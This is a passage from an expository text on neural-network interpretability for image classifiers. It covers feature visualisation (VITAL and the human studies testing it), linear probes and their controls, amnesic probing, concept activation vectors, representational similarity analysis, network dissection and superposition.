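Görgün and colleagues made these pictures with a method, also called VITAL, that matches the generated image's activation statistics to those of real photographs instead of maximising activation. For a class, the reference images are 50 randomly chosen training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 small crops that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. VITAL runs the reference images through the network and, for every channel in a few chosen layers, sorts each image's activations by size and averages the sorted lists.

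Suppose a channel covers four positions, and its averaged list is 3, 1, 0, 0. The generated image contains a repeated pattern and currently gives 5, 4, 2, 0. VITAL compares the two lists in order of size, from largest to smallest. The mean squared difference is (2² + 3² + 2² + 0²)/4 = 4.25, and the search changes the pixels to reduce it. This removes the repeats, which are a common flaw in ordinary visualisations.

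Sorting also discards the positions of the activations, so this comparison does not ensure that the parts of an object are in the right places. Görgün and colleagues report that some pictures, such as those of a Persian cat and a husky, have an unrealistic structure because the method loses local detail.

A channel may be active in the reference images without affecting the chosen unit. For example, grass in photographs of birds might activate several channels even when the chosen unit responds to beaks. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation.

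Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge the results in three ways. They rated how well pictures of ten classes fitted the class names, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how well pictures of ten inner units fitted photographs that activated those units. They also described nine class pictures in their own words, without seeing the names, and a language model measured how similar each description was to the correct name. VITAL did best in all three. It received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods, and its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than theirs.

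These results show that VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise, but some of that advantage came from how the test was designed. In the second part, people compared each picture with photographs that excited the unit, and VITAL had made its pictures by imitating the activations that such photographs produce.

### What the reference photographs contribute

The class pictures are clear largely because of the reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model, to classify the pictures. It chose the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50 classes, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. When the researchers mixed 20 photographs of other things into the reference set, VITAL's figure fell to 47.3%. When they chose the reference photographs without regard to class, the pictures became meaningless.

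A more basic problem is that VITAL's usual method for picturing a class doesn't use the weights that turn activations into the class's logit. It matches activations in earlier layers to those produced by photographs of the class. If the toy classifier's training photographs showed wolves in snow, VITAL's picture for "wolf" would include snow even if we set the weight from snow to "wolf" to 0. The picture shows features the network detects in photographs of wolves, which may include features that don't affect the "wolf" logit.

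Weighting by relevance uses the class's weights again. When Görgün and colleagues did this for "agaric", a mushroom, the stem disappeared, leaving only the cap and the colour of its spores. They acknowledge a trade-off for classes between how easy the pictures are for people to understand and how faithful they are to the network's reasoning.

The evidence is better for units inside the network. For 90 units in ResNet-50, VITAL's pictures produced slightly more activation on average than the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. Pictures from MACO and the ordinary Fourier method produced less, although both methods are supposed to maximise activation. So the reference images apparently helped the search find images that activate the unit, as well as images that look good.

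### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

If a visualisation shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs will excite the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. People in the main version saw nine images that excited a channel strongly and nine that excited it least. The images were either visualisations or ImageNet photographs. People then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought excited it more.

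Visualisations helped people, but less than photographs did. People were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more confident when they answered correctly. Neither experience with neural networks nor using channels that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret made a significant difference.

Testing with photographs may favour photographs as explanations, but the visualisations are meant to explain how the network handles photographs. A stronger defence of generated images is that photographs may show only what tends to accompany the cause of a unit's response. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of them activates a unit. Olah and colleagues give this as a reason for generating images, since the generated image need not include a face if eyes are enough.

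Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. One square reduced the unit's activation as much as possible, and the other reduced it as little as possible. People had to say which copy excited the unit more. Fifty people did the task with each kind of help.

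| Task | With visualisations | With photographs | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more exciting photograph, 10 people | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Same task, 23 other people | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Same task and people, but with only one strongly exciting image as a guide | about 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose the less damaging square | about 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% in every row. In the last row, people did fairly well without any guide, and visualisations added about seven percentage points. Photographs added about as much, so there was no sign that visualisations were better at separating the features that cause a unit to respond from those that usually appear with them.

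To check whether these results were specific to GoogLeNet, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) with 767 units from nine networks, including vision transformers and networks trained on 400 million images. Photographs were more helpful than visualisations for every network. Adversarial training made ResNet-50's visualisations more useful, but they were still much less useful than photographs.

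The same study also shows that people learned little from either kind of image about how a unit responds to photographs that activate it somewhat less. The test photographs had come from the extremes of each unit's range. For two networks, the researchers instead drew them from around the 99th percentile of activation, which is still very high. People who had seen visualisations did little better than guessing, and accuracy dropped sharply among those who had seen photographs.

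VITAL might do better, but the published comparison includes only generated pictures, so we don't know whether photographs would have done as well. Görgün and colleagues ran a second study with 42 people, based on the task with covered squares. For inner units of ResNet-50, people were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. For class units, the figures were 100%, 92.9% and 90.5%. The class figures fit 42 answers per method, so MACO's score would mean three mistakes. People were right about 67% of the time with the Fourier method in the 2021 study, so the new questions were probably much easier.

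### Do visualisations and photographs excite the same units?

People might predict poorly because the pictures are hard to read or, more seriously, because the network handles generated images differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) show that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its labels for photographs. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary Inception-V1.

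They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations of each class's logit with the Fourier method. At each layer, they compared the activations for these images with those for photographs the network had classified correctly. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are the most active for both images. They rescaled it so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes.

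The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations produced by a visualisation of "cat" would resemble those produced by a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza about as much as those produced by a photograph of a cat. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The images might fail this check simply because they look unfamiliar. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Two photographs of the same kind of unfamiliar object still resembled each other more than visualisations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. So ordinary unfamiliarity isn't enough to explain the result, although visualisations may differ much more from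 the network's training images than any of these photographs do.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This goes somewhat further than the check supports, because the correlation compares activations position by position. Photographs of any class usually have an object near the middle and a background around it, whereas visualisations often repeat a pattern all over the image. A "cat" visualisation could excite the right channels in the wrong places and still score near 0, because photographs of other classes share the usual layout. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap is due to layout. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a picture that raises the "cat" logit does so through the same units as a photograph of a cat.

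Passing the check wouldn't prove that a visualisation is right either. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. For VITAL, a pass would be even weaker evidence, because the method is designed to make an image's activations resemble those of photographs.

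### What the maximum leaves open

Even a perfect visualisation shows only the image that excites a unit most, or at best that image and the one that excites it least. Suppose that *x* is the amount of fur in an image, from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible, and compare two units:

*f*(*x*) = *x*¹⁰  and  *g*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰

Both activations keep rising as the amount of fur increases, from 0 when there is none to 1 when it fills the image. The two units would therefore have identical visualisations. But for a photograph with a moderate amount of fur (*x* = 0.5), the first unit barely responds (*f* is about 0.001), while the second responds almost as strongly as it can (*g* is about 0.999). Anyone predicting these activations from the visualisations alone would have to give the same answer for both units, and would be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of them.

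Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let a unit's activation be any function of an image, and suppose we know its minimum and maximum values and exactly which images produce them. If we guess the midpoint of those two values for every other image, we are never wrong by more than half the range. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit and any method, there is a unit with the same visualisations for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some image. They also prove that no method is guaranteed to predict correctly even whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

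The proof uses functions simpler than *f* and *g*. One stays at its minimum until halfway, then rises in a straight line to its maximum. The other rises in a straight line, reaches its maximum halfway and stays there. Neural networks can compute such functions exactly, so knowing that the function comes from a network doesn't help. Knowing that it never falls as *x* increases doesn't help either.

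Knowing how steep the function can be sometimes helps. If an activation goes from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1, it must follow the straight line between those endpoints, so the visualisation determines the whole function. But if the slope can be as high as 2, both functions from the proof are possible again.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how often trained networks contain units that would mislead someone in this way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues leave that question open, but they point out that their examples are simple functions that training could easily produce. Still, people in the prediction experiments did better than chance, so many real units must behave in ways that people can partly guess from their extremes, though it is hard to know in advance which ones.

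The theorem also gives no reason to prefer photographs, because the same argument applies to the five or ten photographs that excite a unit most. Two units can respond identically to all of those and differently to the rest. People still predicted 92% of answers correctly with photographs in the first experiment, so a worst-case theorem can rule out a guarantee without showing much about how well a method works in practice.

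For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues started the search from photographs and measured how sharply its direction turned in the first steps. People tended to understand units better when the search turned less (the rank correlation between turning and accuracy was −0.36). That fits the idea that simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes. But the correlation was weaker when turning was measured over the whole search, and another measure of how straight the path was had no significant relationship with accuracy.

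### Pictures as hypotheses

The strongest argument for feature visualisation is that it suggests what to test. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding on its own. When their varied images suggested that the supposed dog-head unit responded to fur, they checked photographs, and the spoon was good evidence that the unit didn't need a dog's head to respond. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. Researchers who trace circuits through a network often use visualisations to name the parts, and they can test those names by altering the network.

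An unreliable visualisation can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, even ones that turn out to be wrong, as long as someone tests them. The pictures for "pineapple" suggest that ResNet-50 recognises pineapples partly by the fruit around them. Researchers could test this by comparing the network's "pineapple" logit for a pineapple alone, the same pineapple in a bowl of fruit, and a bowl of fruit without a pineapple.

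Visualisation helps less when nobody knows which combination of units to visualise. To get a picture of snow alone from the mixed version of the toy classifier, the search would have to maximise the second mixed unit's activation minus the first's, and nobody would have a particular reason to try that combination. Olah and colleagues admitted in 2017 that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations of units. When people can already name a property, such as snow, labelled photographs can help, because a program can search for the combination that best separates photographs with snow from those without it.

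## Reading categories out of a network's activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds the combination of units that best reveals a property such as snow. To train one, researchers freeze the network, run labelled photographs through it, and record the vector of activations *h* that one layer produces for each photograph. They then fit

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* has a row of weights for each label and *b* has a constant for each label. Only *W* and *b* change during the fitting. The probe's accuracy on new photographs measures how well a weighted sum of that layer's activations can recover the property, and repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the network this becomes possible.

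In the mixed version of the toy classifier, a snow probe would give the second mixed unit a positive weight and the first a negative weight of the same size. For the husky, weights of 1 and −1 give 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, which is the snow activation in the original version. Training finds this combination, but only if someone has thought of snow and labeled the photographs for it.

### Where categories become readable

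Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In one example, they trained a probe to predict the ImageNet classes after each of the 16 blocks of layers in ResNet-50, a leading classifier of the time. They averaged each channel over all positions in the image before giving it to the probe.

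| Position | Channels | Probe's error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| After block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| After block 3 | 256 | 88% |
| After block 4 | 512 | 87% |
| After block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| After block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| After block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| After block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| After block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error falls almost steadily with depth, although training directly requires only the last layer to make the classes readable. Later layers also have more channels, which gives the probe more inputs, but this explains little of the improvement. The error hardly changes at two of the three points where the number of channels doubles, and it drops from 77% to 51% across layers that all have 1,024 channels.

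Later layers put information about the photograph into a format that is easier to use, but they don't add any, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as a page of computer code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person couldn't read it quickly enough to recognize the lion in time to escape.

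Broad categories seem to become readable at earlier layers than narrow ones. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a probe that separated animals from objects in ResNet152 stopped improving around layer 124, while a probe for 300 classes reached its best accuracy only at the end of the network.

Vision transformers follow this pattern less neatly. Each block mixes information between patches, then expands each patch's vector in a wide layer of units and shrinks it back to its original length. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 of these networks, using 18 sets of images and eight positions within each block. The best position was in a wide layer for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of network and image set. It was at the output of a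 block, where researchers usually look, for only 5.9%.

The choice of position mattered most for images unlike those the networks had trained on. For one version of DINOv2, the best position beat the last block's output by 0.1 percentage points on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and by 8.4 points on quick drawings. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers picked the best position by its accuracy on the test images. The best position moved to earlier layers when they corrupted the test photographs more severely.

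*Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of one vision transformer, also found that middle layers did best on unfamiliar images. After further training on those images, the last layers did best again, which suggests that they specialise in whatever the network was trained to recognise. But the two studies got different results for the wide layer of the last block. It was most often the best layer in the larger study, whereas in the smaller one its accuracy dropped sharply on unfamiliar images. The larger study averaged the vectors of all the patches, while the smaller one used the class token, an extra vector from which the network computes its logits. The networks differed too, so we can't tell which difference mattered, but a claim that a category becomes readable at some layer may depend on how the researchers summarised that layer.

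Categories don't always become easier to read from a network's activations during training. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) describes a vision transformer in which they first became easier to read from the early blocks and then harder. The same measurements on ResNet-50 showed the usual rise in readability.

### What the probe itself learns

A probe is a trained classifier, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a network that represents words in sentences. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. Knowing grammar can't help with this control task, so the probe has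 to memorise each word's tag.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn random tags almost as well as real ones. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

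Photographs don't recur the way words do, but classes do, so a control for the animal probe in ResNet152 could randomly assign each of the 300 classes to one of two groups. Pugs and teapots might then share a group, and the control would test whether a probe can learn the grouping. A probe at the end of the network probably could, because the last block has 2,048 channels. Once each class forms a tight cluster in a space with that many dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any grouping of 300 clusters. Reading "animal" there therefore shows little about whether the network represents animals as a kind. The result at layer 124 is more informative, because the individual classes were not yet fully readable and an arbitrary grouping would probably have been harder to learn.

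*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe learned 74.48% of a set of random tags, so it looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain random tags. If a layer makes each word's identity easy to read, a probe can easily learn random tags attached to words, so the control score depends on the layer as well as on the probe.

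Another check is to probe the same network after randomising its weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) randomised all the weights of BERT, a language network, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a review was positive. The title refers to a study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests.

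Random weights preserve much of the information in the input, and can even make it easier to read. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. So a high probe score at a layer doesn't show that the network learned to represent the category unless the trained network clearly beats a random one. Méloux and colleagues found that this comparison removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of other effects, though they consider it a very low bar. Part of the advantage of the wide layers in vision transformers may have the same explanation, since these layers give a linear probe many more non-linear functions of the image to combine. Probing one of them with random weights would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

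### Readable but unused

A trained network can make a property easy to read and still not use it. Suppose that a new version of the toy classifier registers whether the background is green or brown. Let *g* be 0.5 for green and −0.5 for brown, and replace the muzzle unit with two units whose activations are muzzle + *g* and muzzle − *g*. The class "dog" has a weight of 1 on both, and "wolf" has a weight of 0.9 on both. Everything else stays the same. For a dog with a fur activation of 2, a muzzle activation of 1.5 and no snow, the results are:

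| Background | First unit | Second unit | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Probe (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 1 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 6.7 | 1 |
| Brown | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 0.9 + 1.8 = 6.7 | −1 |

The probe identifies the background colour perfectly, but the colour cancels out of every logit. Both units affect the label, so looking for units with a weight of 0 would not reveal that the classifier ignores colour.

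We can test whether the network uses the information by removing it. If we replace both activations with their average, 1.5, no probe can recover the colour, and the logits stay at 7 and 6.7. A probe for snow would be just as accurate as the one for colour, but removing the information about snow changes the label of the husky in the snow from "wolf" to "dog".

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this test to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used. For a direction *w* of length 1, this means replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·w*)*w*. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict the word at each position. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

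| Property | Directions removed | Probe's accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

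BERT evidently depended on part of speech, but removing information about where phrases start did no harm, even though a probe could read it accurately. Across six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the property's importance was only 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-start result shows that a network may not use a property that a probe can read.

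That exception comes from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to name. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove correlated properties. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 585 directions leaves little information of any kind.

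In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) read categories out of image classifiers without training a probe. At each block, they take the weights that the network uses to compute its logits and apply them to the vectors of individual patches. The correct class generally rose in the ranking from one block to the next. In the last block of one network, it ranked first for 60.7% of the patches.

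They also trained ordinary probes on each patch, and compared the two methods by deleting patches in the order each method scored them and measuring the network's accuracy. In some inner layers, the trained probes read the class more accurately than the network's own weights did. But only the ranking based on the network's own weights significantly predicted which patches the network needed.

In every ImageNet classifier the researchers tested, the share of images with at least one patch that ranked the correct class first was higher than the network's accuracy. So even in some images that a network misclassifies, the activations at one or more patches rank the correct class first. This is not very surprising, because an image has many patches and each is another chance to match the correct class. When the researchers deleted every patch that showed the object, 38.7% of the remaining background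 patches still ranked its class first, which suggests that the weights for a class also reflect the surroundings where the object usually appears.

### Moving along the direction of a concept

TCAV, the concept-based method that Adebayo and colleagues tested on planted artefacts, connects a probe to the network's answer without removing anything. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with examples of a concept, such as 30 photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. They train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the stripes. The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept, for one image, is

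*S* = ∇*h*ₖ · *v*

where ∇*h*ₖ lists how fast the logit for class *k* changes with each activation in the layer. *S* is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive.

In the toy classifier with the coloured backgrounds, the direction for green has equal and opposite components along the two new units. "Dog" weights these units equally, so its sensitivity to green is 0. The sensitivity to snow is 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "dog". A plain probe would detect both green and snow perfectly, but it wouldn't show this difference in sensitivity.

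Kim and colleagues tried the method on GoogLeNet and Inception-V3. Many results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The class "dogsled" was sensitive to Siberian huskies, which often appear in front of a sled but are not part of it.

The score counts only the sign of *S*, so a weight of 0.001 from snow to "wolf" would give the toy classifier the same perfect score as a weight of 1. The direction also depends on which random photographs the researchers use, and even a meaningless set of examples produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the direction is roughly inversely proportional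 to the number of random examples, so using four times as many would roughly halve the typical deviation.

More examples don't help if they all show something else alongside the concept. If all the photographs of green backgrounds also show dogs, the direction for "green" will point partly towards fur, and the network's "dog" output will appear sensitive to green even if it isn't. Kim and colleagues found that a direction can absorb what accompanies a concept when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the direction for "CEO". The top three pictures were of pinstripes.

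In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested for the problem in a skin-cancer classifier. They pasted the outline of a microscope lens onto some test images of melanoma. The classifier had never seen the lens in training, so it couldn't have learned to rely on the outline. But as they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for 18 artefacts and diagnoses. Scores based on concept vectors fluctuated but stayed high throughout.

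Their alternative, ICON, considers all the named concepts together. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and the diagnosis, and gives any shared variance to whichever contributes most. It assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers of the classifier trained without it. In classifiers trained with the lens on more of the melanoma images, the lens's share of the importance in the logits was larger, reaching 43%. ICON also reports how much variance the concepts leave unexplained, which can warn a user that the list may be incomplete.

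Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor prevents false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut that nearly always appears with a stronger concept. Like the other methods in this group, ICON needs someone to name and label the concepts first.

### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by how far apart each one places the same images. For each system, researchers make a table with a row and a column for every image. Each cell records how different the patterns of activity for two images are, often as 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the patterns. They then measure how well the two tables agree. They don't need to match the units of the two systems, so they can compare a network with a brain scan or with people's judgements of which things belong together.

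Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, used pictures of six animals and of the six settings where they usually live, such as polar bears and ice. The animals stood against neutral backgrounds, so the picture of a polar bear showed no ice. In one idealised similarity table, animals resembled other animals and scenes other scenes, while in another, each animal resembled its own setting. The late layers of ImageNet classifiers closely matched people's judgements of which animals and scenes go together.

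In 19 people, visual brain areas mainly separated animals from scenes, and only frontal and parietal areas showed a small effect of the pairing of animals with their settings. That effect may come partly from the task, because participants in the scanner were judging how often each picture went with the previous one. In the networks, the effect depended on how often the animals and settings had appeared together in the training photographs. A network can therefore match people's judgement that polar bears belong with ice because the two appeared together in training, just as the toy classifier associates wolves with snow. Such a match doesn't show that the network recognises the animal the way people do.

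Kataoka and colleagues found high correlations between a network and people using confusions between categories instead of similarity judgements. These correlations have the same limitation, because they don't show which features produce the arrangement.

Two systems can also compute the same thing and have different tables. Take a picture of the husky in the snow, one of the same husky on grass, and one of it in snow but facing away, so that the muzzle activation is 0. In the original toy classifier, the distance from the first picture is 1 for the picture on grass and 1.5 for the one facing away. In the mixed version, these distances are 2.24 and 2.12, so their order is reversed, although the two versions give the same logits for every image.

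### When the largest signal is not the most important

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues show how misleading such comparisons can be. They trained a small network to output two features of a list of ones and zeros. The easy feature was a linear function of the input, and the hard one was a highly non-linear function. The network learned to output both perfectly, even for inputs it had not seen. Its last layer computed each feature as a weighted sum of the same activations, so the two features played the same kind of role at that point.

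Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in those activations and the hard one only about 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even units that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

A small signal can affect the next layer as much as a large one, because that layer can give it a larger weight. Suppose the easy feature sets one activation to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets another to 1 or −1. If each value is equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. But if the next layer multiplies these activations by 1 and 3 respectively, each feature contributes 3 or −3.

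Many standard analyses use variance as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and in this network the first few components separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature but barely by the hard one. Regression that predicts one system's activity from another's, or from a list of features, has the same bias because it can explain most of the variance and still miss the hard feature.

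In similarity analysis, the network that computed both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to one another either. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on several features at once, networks that computed only hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs.

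Part of the bias towards simple features arises because networks usually learn them first, and training on the hard feature first reduced the bias. The rest arises largely because a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on using different sets of intermediate boundaries, which produce different patterns of activity. Convolutional networks and transformers have similar biases, which favour features that are common in the training data as well as simple ones.

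Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why quite different networks match brain recordings about equally well. The networks may all share the easiest features, which dominate the comparison. The result also affects ICON, which reports shares of variance. A shortcut with a small signal and a large weight could receive a small share in an inner layer even if it determined many of the labels. Rane and colleagues' tests on simulated images don't rule this out, because the tests also defined a concept's true importance as a share of variance.

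Giving every dimension equal weight, regardless of variance, wouldn't solve the problem, because the analysis would then mostly measure noise. The network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last activations have no effect on its answers. Interventions help to confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased tools.

Homomorphic encryption is the extreme case, because the activity looks meaningless to anyone without the key. Such schemes are slow, so Lampinen and colleagues think practical limits may push brains and networks towards more readable formats.

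They don't conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The easy feature did affect the network's answers, and the network that computed both features looked like the easy-feature networks because they shared a computation. They worry that researchers who study whatever gives the strongest signal could keep finding simple features and overlook others that matter as much. They recommend characterising a system's behaviour as fully as possible, then checking whether the features found so far account for all of it.

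In their small network, that check would show that the easy feature leaves one of the two outputs unexplained. A linear probe could then read the hard feature perfectly, since the last layer already does so with a weighted sum. But training the probe requires labels for the hard feature, and in an image classifier researchers may not know what to label.

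## Breaking activations down into features

A probe can find only properties that someone has thought to label. Researchers can avoid this limit by splitting the activations into components and then working out what each component corresponds to. Single units are the obvious components to try first, because the network is already divided into them.

### What single units respond to

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, automated this search for convolutional networks. They put together a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies. For each unit, the program finds a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. The area above the threshold is the unit's active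 area. The unit's score for a concept is

(pixels in both the active area and the concept's area) / (pixels in either)

with both counts summed over the images. A unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for the concept, and a unit that passes for several concepts gets the name of the best one.

That cut-off is low. If the dogs in the collection cover as many pixels as a unit's active area, the unit counts as a dog detector even if only 8% of its active area falls on dogs. But high scores are hard to reach, because the active area is small by definition. If dogs cover ten times as many pixels as the active area, a unit that responds only to dogs can't score above 0.1. The best detectors, for buses and aeroplanes, scored above 0.25.

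In AlexNet, units in the early layers responded mostly to colours and textures, and those in later layers mostly to objects. People accepted the automatic labels more often for units in the last convolutional layer (71% of votes) than for those in the first (37%). The training task also affected which kinds of units a network had. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour units, presumably because it never received colour as input.

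Zhou and colleagues then tested whether individual units are more meaningful than other directions in activation space. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that loses no information, much as the mixed version of the toy classifier does with muzzle and snow. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the units did, whereas they should have matched about as many if all directions were equally meaningful. The rotation barely changed the network's accuracy at recognising scenes, which was 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the originals after the researchers retrained the later layers.

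Units line up with human concepts far better than random directions do, but well-chosen directions might line up better still, and some units clearly respond to more than one thing. One GoogLeNet unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets. Zhou and colleagues describe these as generalisations, which is plausible for horses and dogs. The second unit might respond to smooth, pale, rounded shapes, or it might carry two unrelated features, and we couldn't tell which from its single best label.

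### Three features in two units

Superposition would explain why unrelated features share a unit. Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features: fur, wheels and snow. It can give them directions 120° apart, such as (0.87, 0.5) for fur, (−0.87, 0.5) for wheels and (0, −1) for snow. The activations for a photograph are the sum of the directions for the features it contains. To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the results.

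| Photograph contains | First unit | Second unit | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Snow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wheels | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Snow | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit is equally active for fur and for wheels, so the photographs that activate it show two unrelated things. The network can still tell fur from wheels. If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, it reads any feature that appears alone without error. When fur and wheels appear together, interference halves both readings, and when all three features appear, the activations are the same as for a blank wall. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. Real layers have hundreds of units, so their features can overlap much less.

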